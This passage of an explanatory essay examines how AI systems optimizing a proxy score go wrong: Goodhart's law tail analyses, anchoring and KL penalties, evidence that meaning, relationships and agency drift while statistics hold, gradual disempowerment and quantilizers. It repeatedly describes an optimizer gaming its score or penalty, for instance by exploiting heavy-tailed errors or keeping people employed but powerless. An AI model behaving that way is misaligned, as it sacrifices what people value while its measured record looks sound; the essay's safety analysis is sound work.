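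Value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if this world starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to the same 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimization does harm, and Neth concludes that it is too weak. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough, and here the floor at 0 limits how much beauty the optimizer can trade away.

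Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth shows this by mapping x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. The ranking of states stays the same, and the optimizer still ends up with no beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one unmentioned feature, so maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts at 3 and 3, because no world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails if it starts at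 2 and 2.

Applied to friendship, Actual Balance is the claim that no attainable world without friendship would be better than ours. Many people would agree, even though such a world might have no disease or war. The claim is least convincing for people whose lives are already terrible, since their position is like the start at 2 and 2.

Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy, which is the gap between the best possible value and the value the proxy leads to. Here the gap is about 2.4, and that is the most value it would be worth giving up to find the true utility function and maximise that instead.

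If nobody can find it, he recommends what he calls "chill optimization". The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when things start getting worse, and looks for a better proxy before going on. The AI must also let people switch it off. The designer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult to tell, because the damage may arrive late, and a natural disaster in the same year could hide a benefit or be mistaken for a failure of the proxy.

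### Four attributes under an anchoring penalty

An invented example shows what the model implies for an anchoring penalty. A society has four attributes (income, health, friendship and freedom), each starting at 5. As in the recommender example, their squares can add up to at most 100, none can fall below 0, and value is their sum, which starts at 20. The score counts only income. The table shows where a strong optimizer ends up, depending on which attributes the penalty holds at 5.

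| Held at 5 | Income | Health | Friendship | Freedom | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Health | 8.66 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.66 |
| Health and friendship | 7.07 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 17.07 |
| Health, friendship and freedom | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

If the penalty covers only health, income rises to √(100 − 25), or about 8.66. Friendship and freedom fall to 0, and value drops from 20 to 13.66, while the measured distance from the starting world is zero.

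Raising λ doesn't help here either. If the distance is the absolute change in health, every λ above about 0.58 keeps health at 5 and leads to the same world. Adding features does help, and even the penalty on health alone prevents more than a third of the loss.

Suppose the designer also includes income in the distance and sets the penalty so that the optimizer stops at an income of 6. Income and health now use 61 of the 100, which leaves 39 for friendship and freedom. If the AI splits this evenly, they are at about 4.42 each and value is 19.83. If it lets both fall to 0, value is 11. The score and the distance are the same in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't favor the better one.

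The bad end of this range is less likely if the AI is efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Raising income from 5 to 6 takes 11 units of resources, and an AI that took no more than that from friendship and freedom would leave value at 19.74 or above. The result would be much worse only if the AI were careless or had another use for the resources, such as making it more certain that income reaches 6.

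A limit of this kind can also do good. The case so far starts from the best possible state, where any change lowers value. If income instead starts at 2 and the other three attributes at 5.5, value starts at 18.5. With health held at 5.5 and income limited to 5, an efficient AI raises value to between 19.81 and 19.96.

### Proxies that are only slightly wrong

An objective that depends on everything that matters can still be dangerous if it gets a few cases wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with finitely many states, where the AI's values match human values on all but a small share of states. If humans regard no state as perfect, misjudging the value of a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

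Their example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Humans give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of turning one train, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The AI assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1.

Cross and colleagues describe optimizing power with a number k. If all states are equally likely at the start, one of their optimizers reaches each state with a probability proportional to e^(k × the AI's value for that state). The table applies that formula to the junction.

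| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

The AI makes the same mistake in every row, but the effect of that mistake grows with the AI's power, from hardly mattering to deciding the outcome.

This result shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce one. With only four states at the junction, anyone would check for a crash, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches. Anchoring is also well suited to this kind of error, because crashes are rare in railway records and a distance measure that included them would put a crash far from the reference.

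Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. To specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

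An anchoring penalty doesn't automatically avoid this, since the score minus λ times the distance is itself a fixed function of outcomes. Millions of recorded lives supply far more information than any designer could write down, but only the information that bears on what people value counts. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, which is close to what defenders of the penalty hope it will do.

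### How extreme the errors can be

A different line of work leaves attributes aside and considers only the size of the proxy's errors. Write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. Whether these also have a high G depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how common extreme values are.

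If errors follow a bell curve, which has light tails, very large ones almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, extreme values are rare but do occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually only one of them is extreme. So if errors have a heavier tail than the goal, an extremely high score is probably due mostly to error.

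Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes.

| Form | The true goal as selection on the proxy tightens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The goal has a heavy tail and the errors a light one |
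| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades to zero | Goal and errors both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | The goal has a light tail, and the errors have a heavy one and are unrelated to it |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors are largest where the goal is lowest |

In the benign case, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal. If the goal has a variance of 4, the proxy's errors have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, each extra point on the proxy brings an average gain of about 0.8 points in the goal.

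El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how selection can stop helping. They take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors unrelated to it. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, the goal rises as selection increases, then levels off. With heavier tails, it rises, then falls sharply to the average of an unselected option. The paper uses "strong" more broadly than the table does, for any case in which proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

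When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, even mild selection on it can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. That share is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. An AI that picks the best of a billion possible worlds is far more selective than that.

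El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users grow attached to whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this attachment, but its correlation with the true goal is 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best scores 56,539 on the true goal. The algorithm that ranks highest on the proxy scores 61,099 there but only 986 on the true goal. They suspect that heavy-tailed errors are more likely when an algorithm changes the people it serves, because small effects can reinforce themselves. An AI that rearranges a society would change the people in it on a very large scale.

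The strong form requires large errors to go together with low value. Competition for resources can produce this link, because the worlds with the most measured income are the ones where people gave up friendship to get it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the loss has no limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Errors with a lighter tail aren't always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

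An anchoring penalty restrains selection, but whether it restrains the extremes depends on the divergence used. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the KL divergence is inherently weak here. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that in a distribution fitted to the reference lives, the score overrates a life by more than t points with probability 1/t³. The AI then moves one person in a thousand into lives that the score overrates by more than a million points. The average score rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.034, not much more than the 0.02 for a rise in the share of city residents from 50% to 59.9%.

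If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the KL divergence for the same move would be about 500 million. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, would be about a trillion even with the heavy tail, so a designer can block this move by choosing another divergence.

The designer could also limit each life's score, for example to between 0 and 100. Changing one life in a thousand would then add at most 0.1 to the average, and no gain in the average could outweigh the penalty for a distance of more than 100/λ. This removes the heavy tail, but worlds near the limit may still be ranked in the wrong order.

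In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give some evidence on how often optimisation goes too far. They trained simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, on proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the optimisation pressure. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for human societies. They also propose a way of stopping optimisation early that provably avoids the fall.

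Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on how far developers optimise it. Their claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which tie each outcome to particular tails and to how the errors depend on the goal. Nobody has measured those tails or that dependence for a learned score of human wellbeing, and researchers can't measure them from the reference lives, because the largest errors are likely to be in worlds where nobody has lived.

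## How meaning, relationships and agency can change while the statistics hold

Nobody has lived in the worlds that a powerful optimizer might choose, but people have lived through wars, grown rich, lost their faith and made friends with chatbots, and researchers have recorded which statistics changed when they did. This evidence bears on the third step of the argument against a workable distance, that legible features can diverge from what people value. Most of it comes from surveys and a few experiments, and philosophers have added hypothetical cases that surveys can't study.

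### Happy lives and meaningful lives

The obvious proxy for meaning is a rating of happiness or life satisfaction. A penalty that held this rating in place would protect meaning well if equally happy people always found their lives about equally meaningful.

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 adults three times within a month for *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*. People rated their agreement with three statements about being happy and three matching ones about having a meaningful life, and decided for themselves what the words meant. The two ratings were closely correlated, at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another. Even at 0.70, people who are equally happy vary about 71% as much as people in general do in how meaningful they rate their lives (√(1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.71).

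Baumeister and colleagues then looked for things that correlated with ratings of happiness or meaning, but not both. Each correlation in the table controls for the other rating, so the last column, which shows correlations with meaning, in effect compares people who are equally happy.

| Answer | Correlation with happiness | Correlation with meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feels good much of the time | 0.65 | 0.06 |
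| Can afford the things they want | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Finds life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Is healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Has a lot of stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Has had many bad things happen | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Is a giver | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Spends time looking after children (parents only) | −0.06 | 0.21 |

Health, spending power and good moods are among the easiest features of a life to record, but none of them was clearly linked to meaning in equally happy people. Stress and past misfortune were linked to more meaning.

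An AI that reduced stress wouldn't necessarily reduce meaning, though. Demanding work can give someone both purpose and stress, and a nurse whose hospital fixed its rota would be less stressed without losing that purpose. But an AI that removed the stress by removing the work could take away the purpose too. Baumeister and colleagues also call their results tentative, because they tested so many correlations that some would have looked strong by chance.

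Records of momentary mood have a similar weakness. *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* describes a study in which Choi and colleagues sampled people's activities and feelings during the day. People reported more happiness and less meaning while watching television or going to a party, and less happiness and more meaning while working or visiting a hospital. An optimizer that could change how people spend their hours would raise the mood score by replacing work and hospital visits with television and parties. Asking about more emotions might help detect this. In samples of 158 and 435 people, Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, found that satisfaction and a lack of regret were among the best signs of a happy life, while hope and passion were among the best signs of a meaningful one.

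### Rich countries and poor countries

The split between satisfaction and meaning is much wider when researchers compare whole countries. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, used a Gallup poll of 132 nations. According to the news site Today, Gallup asked respondents, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Life satisfaction was substantially higher in wealthy nations, but meaning was higher in poor ones.

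Yet Oishi remarks in Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* that Americans who are highly satisfied with their lives also tend to find them highly meaningful. Both patterns can hold at once, as these invented ratings show.

| Person | Satisfaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First person in a poor country | 4 | 7 |
| Second person in a poor country | 6 | 9 |
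| First person in a rich country | 7 | 5 |
| Second person in a rich country | 9 | 7 |

Within each country, more satisfied people find more meaning. The rich country, however, has higher average satisfaction (8 against 5) and lower average meaning (6 against 8). A designer who compared people only with their compatriots would conclude that satisfaction is a good guide to meaning. But an AI that rearranges a society changes conditions for everyone at once, which is more like the difference between two countries than between two neighbours.

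*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in its first wave, which covered 202,898 people in 22 countries. Many richer countries did comparatively well on financial security but often scored lower on meaning and the quality of relationships. Across countries, average meaning fell as GDP per person rose. Japan's scores on employment and pain were among its best relative to other countries, but it had the lowest average of all 22 on meaning, purpose and having an intimate friend.

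Translation and local habits of answering could explain some of this, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the averages as a ranking. They doubt that a habit of choosing the middle of the scale fully explains Japan's low scores, since the pattern persists on yes-or-no measures.

Neither study shows that getting richer destroys meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues say they aren't claiming this, and think it quite possible that the decline of religion in richer countries explains much of the pattern. Oishi and Diener also found that religion explained part of the pattern in their study. But a penalty on incomes and satisfaction would still miss the loss of whatever people got from religion, as long as both numbers stayed the same.

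The pursuit of economic growth may also be the closest we have come to a whole society optimising a proxy. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, warn that governments which make growth their central priority might inadvertently sacrifice meaning, character or relationships. But governments have always had other aims too, and voters who could complain, whereas an AI system under an anchoring penalty might optimise its score far more single-mindedly.

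### When people change how they use the scale

An average can also stay the same because people have changed what they mean by the numbers. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10. After having a kidney stone, which is much worse, they rate the same chronic pain at 5.

Economists call this rescaling. On a satisfaction question, people seem to treat 0 as the worst life they could be living and 10 as the best, and to place their own life somewhere between the two. We can write this as

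rating = 10 × (h − w) / (b − w)

where h is how satisfied someone actually is, w is the satisfaction they associate with the worst possible life, and b is the satisfaction they associate with the best. Suppose w is 0, b is 10 and h is 7, so the person answers 7. Conditions then get worse. Their satisfaction falls to 4.9, and the best life they can imagine for themselves falls to 7. They still answer 7, although they have lost 30% of their satisfaction.

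Something like this may have happened in Ukraine. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report that Ukrainians' average life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. They correct for rescaling by comparing people's answers at the time with their later ratings of the same period, allowing for memory errors. The corrected figures show that the invasion had a significant negative effect. They also show a worldwide decline in 2020, when more than half the world's population was under lockdown but reported average satisfaction barely moved.

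Rescaling can also hide improvements. Average satisfaction in several countries has stayed flat through decades of economic growth, a puzzle economists call the Easterlin paradox. Prati and Senik's series for the United States, corrected for rescaling, rises substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, using about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022. If people's scales have stretched, the same event should move their answers by fewer points than it used to. Harrison examined unemployment, the death of a spouse and three changes in relationships, and found that their average effect on reported satisfaction had fallen by about 35%. If these events affect people as much as they used to, the scale has become about 1.5 times as wide (1/0.65). Harrison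 estimates that actual happiness could be up to 50% higher than people's answers suggest.

Many economists instead prefer the hedonic treadmill explanation, in which people's expectations rise with their incomes, so they really are no more satisfied than before. Prati and Senik accept that the two explanations predict the same data and that no study has definitively separated them. Harrison points out that studies in which people rate fictional lives usually find only modest rescaling, and that Prati and Senik's correction depends on errors of memory staying the same over the years. A weakness of his own method is that losing a job may simply hurt less than it did in 1991, although he allows for people's ages and for how common unemployment was around them.

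There are other ways to test whether people's scales have changed. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* describes having people draw their satisfaction over the past ten years as a single line, so that they judge the whole period by one standard. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* looks at behaviour, because if scales had stretched, people's reported happiness should have become a weaker guide to what they do when they are unhappy.

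The Ukrainians may have felt as satisfied as before the invasion, or they may have felt worse and used a more forgiving scale. Either way, the average showed no sign of the war, so an anchoring penalty based on that average would not have registered it. Other records did, because deaths and destroyed homes are easy to count. An AI that chose what people see of other lives could lower their idea of the best possible life without leaving such evidence.

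### Company and closeness

The most readily available statistics on relationships are household status and hours of company. Household status carries some information, but little about any particular marriage. VanderWeele and colleagues combined answers to twelve questions into an index of flourishing, on which married people averaged 7.34 out of 10 and divorced people 6.85. That gap of about half a point is small compared with the typical spread of individual scores within a country, which was between 1.3 and 2 points. In India and Tanzania, married people scored lower than single people. In six of the 22 countries, widowed people reported the best relationships.

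The amount of time people spend with others isn't much more informative. In Baumeister and colleagues' survey, the time people recalled spending alone correlated only weakly with happiness (−0.13) and meaning (−0.14). Feeling connected to other people correlated more strongly with both, at 0.37 and 0.27.

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, could greatly widen the gap between company and closeness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that varied whether people typed or spoke to a chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. People who used it for longer each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This doesn't establish that the chatbot made them lonely, because the trial didn't randomise daily use, and lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

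*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction. A year is long enough for friendships to fade, but a few weeks may not be. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but they did not assign participants to use or avoid a companion.

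Most randomized trials of chatbot use have been short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with an activity that didn't involve AI over three weeks, and reports that earlier studies of assigned chatbot use lasted three to five weeks.

These studies offer some support for anchoring. If the harm comes from spending less time with people, a time-use diary can record it, and a penalty for reducing hours of human company would push the AI to keep those hours up. But the AI could do this even while people interacted less with each other. If a family spent every evening in the same room, each member talking to an AI companion through an earpiece, a diary would still record evenings at home with family.

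Such a family would also have lost most of what they did for one another. Being a giver had the strongest link with meaning in the table above, and an AI companion that never needs practical help gives its user few chances to be one. A sensible measure of wellbeing might reward an optimizer for meeting everybody's needs directly, which would leave people with very little to do for each other. Their hours of company and number of friends would still look normal.

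### What people could have done instead

Agency is harder to record than meaning or relationships, because it depends on things that didn't happen. Someone has power over part of their life if it would have gone differently had they chosen differently. Karin and Renate, the two invented women, have identical records, but Karin could have left her marriage and Renate could not have left hers.

Statistics about a whole population recover some of this information. If nobody could leave a marriage, the divorce rate would be zero, which is far from the reference. The variety in what people do is therefore some evidence of what they are free to do. This evidence is weaker if the AI is also holding the divorce rate in place, because the AI could steer enough couples into divorce to match the usual rate while everyone else remained as stuck as Renate.

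An older problem with asking people whether they are content with their choices is that they may have adjusted their desires to what seems feasible. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that deprived people often do this, because constant longing for something out of reach would be unbearable. They may then sincerely report being fairly satisfied. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum develops the point in *Women and Human Development* (2000), where she discusses women who had grown up with so little expectation of education, property or decent pay that they didn't regard themselves as wronged. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Correcting for rescaling wouldn't reveal this kind of adaptation, because the adaptation changes what it takes to satisfy people rather than the numbers they use to report their satisfaction.

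The usual objection to discounting what people say they want is that outsiders may impose their own preferences instead. People also adapt well to some limits, as many do after an injury, and it would be insulting to treat their contentment as a sign that something is wrong. Sen and Nussbaum therefore put more weight on what people are able to do and to be. The order of events matters for an anchoring penalty because, if the AI narrows people's options before measuring their satisfaction, part of the drop in satisfaction will already have worn off.

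In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Their feelings are perfect, but they have almost no agency. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not only to experience doing them.

*An everlasting love* describes an experiment in which participants chose between connecting to such a machine, taking a pill that produces pleasure, and taking a pill that improves how they function while they stay in touch with reality. Most chose the last option. The choice was hypothetical, and people may have distrusted the machine or disliked leaving familiar lives behind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want only pleasant feelings.

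Anchoring easily handles Nozick's original experience machine. A person in a tank has no job, commute or evening meal, so almost any distance measure would put their life far from the reference. Anchoring could miss changes that leave people where they were, with the same schedules. Suppose AI systems can do all of a company's work better than its staff. A penalty that holds employment, working hours and salaries near their old levels gives the AI systems a reason to keep the staff on, but not to let their decisions affect anything. People could spend decades writing reports that no one acts on, partly because of the penalty.

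Something similar could happen to a whole society without any AI intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems society depends on, to the point of an existential catastrophe. The paper argues that present trends and incentives could lead to this without a hostile AI. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated firms would need its citizens' work less and have less to fear from their refusal to cooperate. Elections could continue with the usual turnout while the results mattered less and less.

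Records of individuals would be especially poor at detecting this loss of collective influence. One voter almost never decides an election even in a healthy democracy, so each person's own influence would look about the same before and after. A designer could try to measure collective influence directly, for instance by checking how often policy changes after a change of government, but that is a fact about institutions and would not appear in individual life histories.

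*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises how two versions of the scenario, including Kulveit and colleagues', describe the mechanism. It observes that such accounts assume technology keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalls, or if people notice what is happening and take back control, the process may stop well short of catastrophe.

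Researchers can already observe people handing decisions to AI, though on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for "disempowerment potential", a judgment about a conversation that doesn't establish that anyone was harmed. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate was substantially higher when people discussed relationships or how to live, subjects that registers cover least. In some cases, the assistant wrote an entire delicate personal message and the user apparently sent it word for word. A count of messages between two partners would be the same whether they or an assistant had written them.

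Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with greater disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term power over their own lives. If so, a system that optimised for approval would favour conversations that weaken agency. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations had become more common over time.

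### What the ordinary statistics would catch

In ordinary life, the statistics usually change when meaning, relationships or agency do. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* explains why we might expect this. If people have an innate need for meaning, those who lack it will feel worse and rate their lives lower, wherever they live.

Padgett and colleagues provide the best numbers, from the same 22 countries as the Global Flourishing Study. Within countries, life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.52 with meaning and purpose and 0.46 with close relationships. Many surveys, including the one behind the World Happiness Report, instead ask people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life. Answers to that question had lower correlations, 0.41 and 0.36, perhaps because the image of a ladder makes people think of money and status.

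Correlations of this size are useful. If everyone's sense of meaning fell by one standard deviation and satisfaction followed its usual pattern, average satisfaction would fall by about half a standard deviation, which a survey of a thousand people would easily detect. The true correlations may be somewhat weaker, because people gave all these ratings on the same scale in the same survey, and someone who tends to give high ratings will do so throughout.

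The condition that satisfaction follows its usual pattern may not hold. To keep average satisfaction where it is, an AI only has to make up half a standard deviation from another source, and comfort and spending power are strong candidates. Among people who found their lives equally meaningful, being able to afford what they wanted had a correlation of 0.38 with happiness. An optimizer searches for such substitutions, for the reasons in the previous section, whereas the people in Padgett and colleagues' data weren't trying to keep their country's average steady.

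Changes in conditions can also weaken the link between happiness and meaning. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with little money have to rely more on meaning to be happy, because they can't buy other sources of happiness. Richer people can, for example, pay someone else to do their chores, which makes them happier but not necessarily more fulfilled. An AI that made everybody rich and did all the chores would thus weaken the link, and a penalty on changes in happiness would protect meaning less well.

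The link between life satisfaction and the other eleven questions in Padgett and colleagues' study already varies a lot between societies. The average correlation was 0.72 in Hong Kong, 0.60 in the United States and 0.24 in Kenya. Nobody has tested an anchoring penalty on a whole society, so there is no evidence of what the correlation would be in a society that an AI had rearranged.

Religious attendance is easy to measure and a useful indicator of flourishing until someone targets it. VanderWeele and colleagues found that people who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on the flourishing index, compared with 6.86 for people who never went, and frequent attenders scored higher in every country. They think attendance is probably one of the causes of flourishing. A penalty that held attendance in place might have protected something that measures of income and satisfaction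 miss. But an AI could also keep attendance up by offering free lunches, and people who came for the lunch might not get the same benefits as believers.

Some losses show up in records that don't rely on people's opinions of their own lives. According to Psychologie Aktuell, the wealthier nations where people reported less meaning also had higher suicide rates and fewer children per person. A designer who added suicides and births to the distance could detect a loss that average satisfaction doesn't show, and many countries already record both. The AI would then have a reason to keep suicides from rising, which it could do either by giving people something to live for or by watching them more closely.

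## Anchoring to human behaviour instead of a list of features

Whenever a designer adds a statistic to the distance, an optimizer can look for another bad world that matches it. A defender of anchoring can respond by dropping the list of features and comparing the AI's actions with human behaviour instead. People very rarely poison a reservoir, and the same is true of many other terrible things that nobody has thought to write down. If an AI is never more than a hundred times as likely as a person to take any given action, the rarest of these stay rare, even those no designer has imagined. This is the strongest reply to the argument against a workable distance, because it avoids that argument's first step, that a distance needs features of lives to compare.

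### The quantilizer

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a precise design called a quantilizer. It starts from a base policy, here the probability P(a) that a person would take each action a. The AI ranks all actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely a person is to choose it. At q = 1, the AI imitates people. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

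The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes an action is P(a)/q if it keeps the action and 0 if it doesn't, with something in between for an action right at the cutoff. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a)

So the AI's expected harm is at most 1/q times a person's. With q = 0.01, if a person would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster, the AI has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it. The inequality holds for every possible c, so the designer never has to specify the disaster.

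MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, says that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. It also gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. Hardly anyone would try this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either. People often worry that an AI that settles for "good enough" might build a second AI that maximises without restraint. A quantilizer avoids this if the base policy makes it very unlikely, but that protection is weaker if the base policy comes from professional AI developers.

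The next table shows how safety trades off against performance, on the assumption that the scores of human actions follow a bell curve.

| Share kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest possible chance of the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
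| 0.000001 | 4.95 | No limit |

Moving from the top 1% to the top millionth doesn't even double the gain in score, but it removes the protection entirely.

### Rare harms and common kindnesses

The bound is only useful for harms that people rarely cause. Suppose an AI runs night shifts in a care home, and its score counts completed tasks. Human carers sit and talk with a resident on half of their shifts, which leaves less time for tasks. The 1% of human shifts with the most completed tasks may include no conversations. Half of all human shifts have no conversation, so a limit of a hundred times that rate rules out nothing. A quantilizer could therefore stop all conversation with residents and stay within its bound, although it would be very unlikely to set fire to the building.

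In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats an action's true value as its score plus an unrecorded part, and assumes only that the unrecorded part isn't too bad on average when people act. If there is a limit on how good the unrecorded part can be, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. If it can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit on how bad it can be, either plain imitation or plain maximising has a better guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. In human behaviour, unrecorded kindness in some actions can make up for unrecorded neglect in others, and an AI that selects actions by score may keep the neglectful actions and drop the kind ones.

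Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, a player can keep scoring forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers achieved better true results than systems that maximised the flawed score. With a simulated hopping robot, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) was also clearly better than plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, even though it was the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee.

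Quantilizing also needs a way to draw human-like actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, which has learned to produce data like its examples. A rough version is to draw 100 actions from a model of human behaviour and take the one with the highest score. A disaster is then at most 100 times as likely as in a single draw, because it has to appear in at least one of the 100 draws. A comment on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

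### Many choices in a row

The one-in-10,000 guarantee applies to a single choice. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each choice, they have about a 1% chance of causing it at least once in 10,000 choices. For an AI that quantilizes each of those choices separately at q = 0.01, the upper bound on that chance is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out certain disaster.

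The bound weakens even faster for harms that take several unusual steps. Suppose a disaster takes three, and a person would take each of them 1% of the time, independently of the others. A person would then complete all three one time in a million. The AI is allowed to take each step a hundred times as often as a person, so it can complete all three every time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

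A designer can avoid this by having the AI choose a whole plan at once, from the top 1% of plans a person might carry out. The limit for the three-step disaster is then one in 10,000 again. But the AI becomes much less useful, because a long run of excellent choices is about as rare among people as a long run of terrible ones. If a plan contains 10,000 choices whose scores are independent, the top 1% of plans are better than the average plan by only about 0.027 standard deviations per choice, compared with 2.67 when the AI quantilizes each choice separately.

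### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the AI's behaviour and the base policy's, and rarely use quantilizers. Like the quantilizer's bound, this penalty covers every consequence without a list, but it is much looser.

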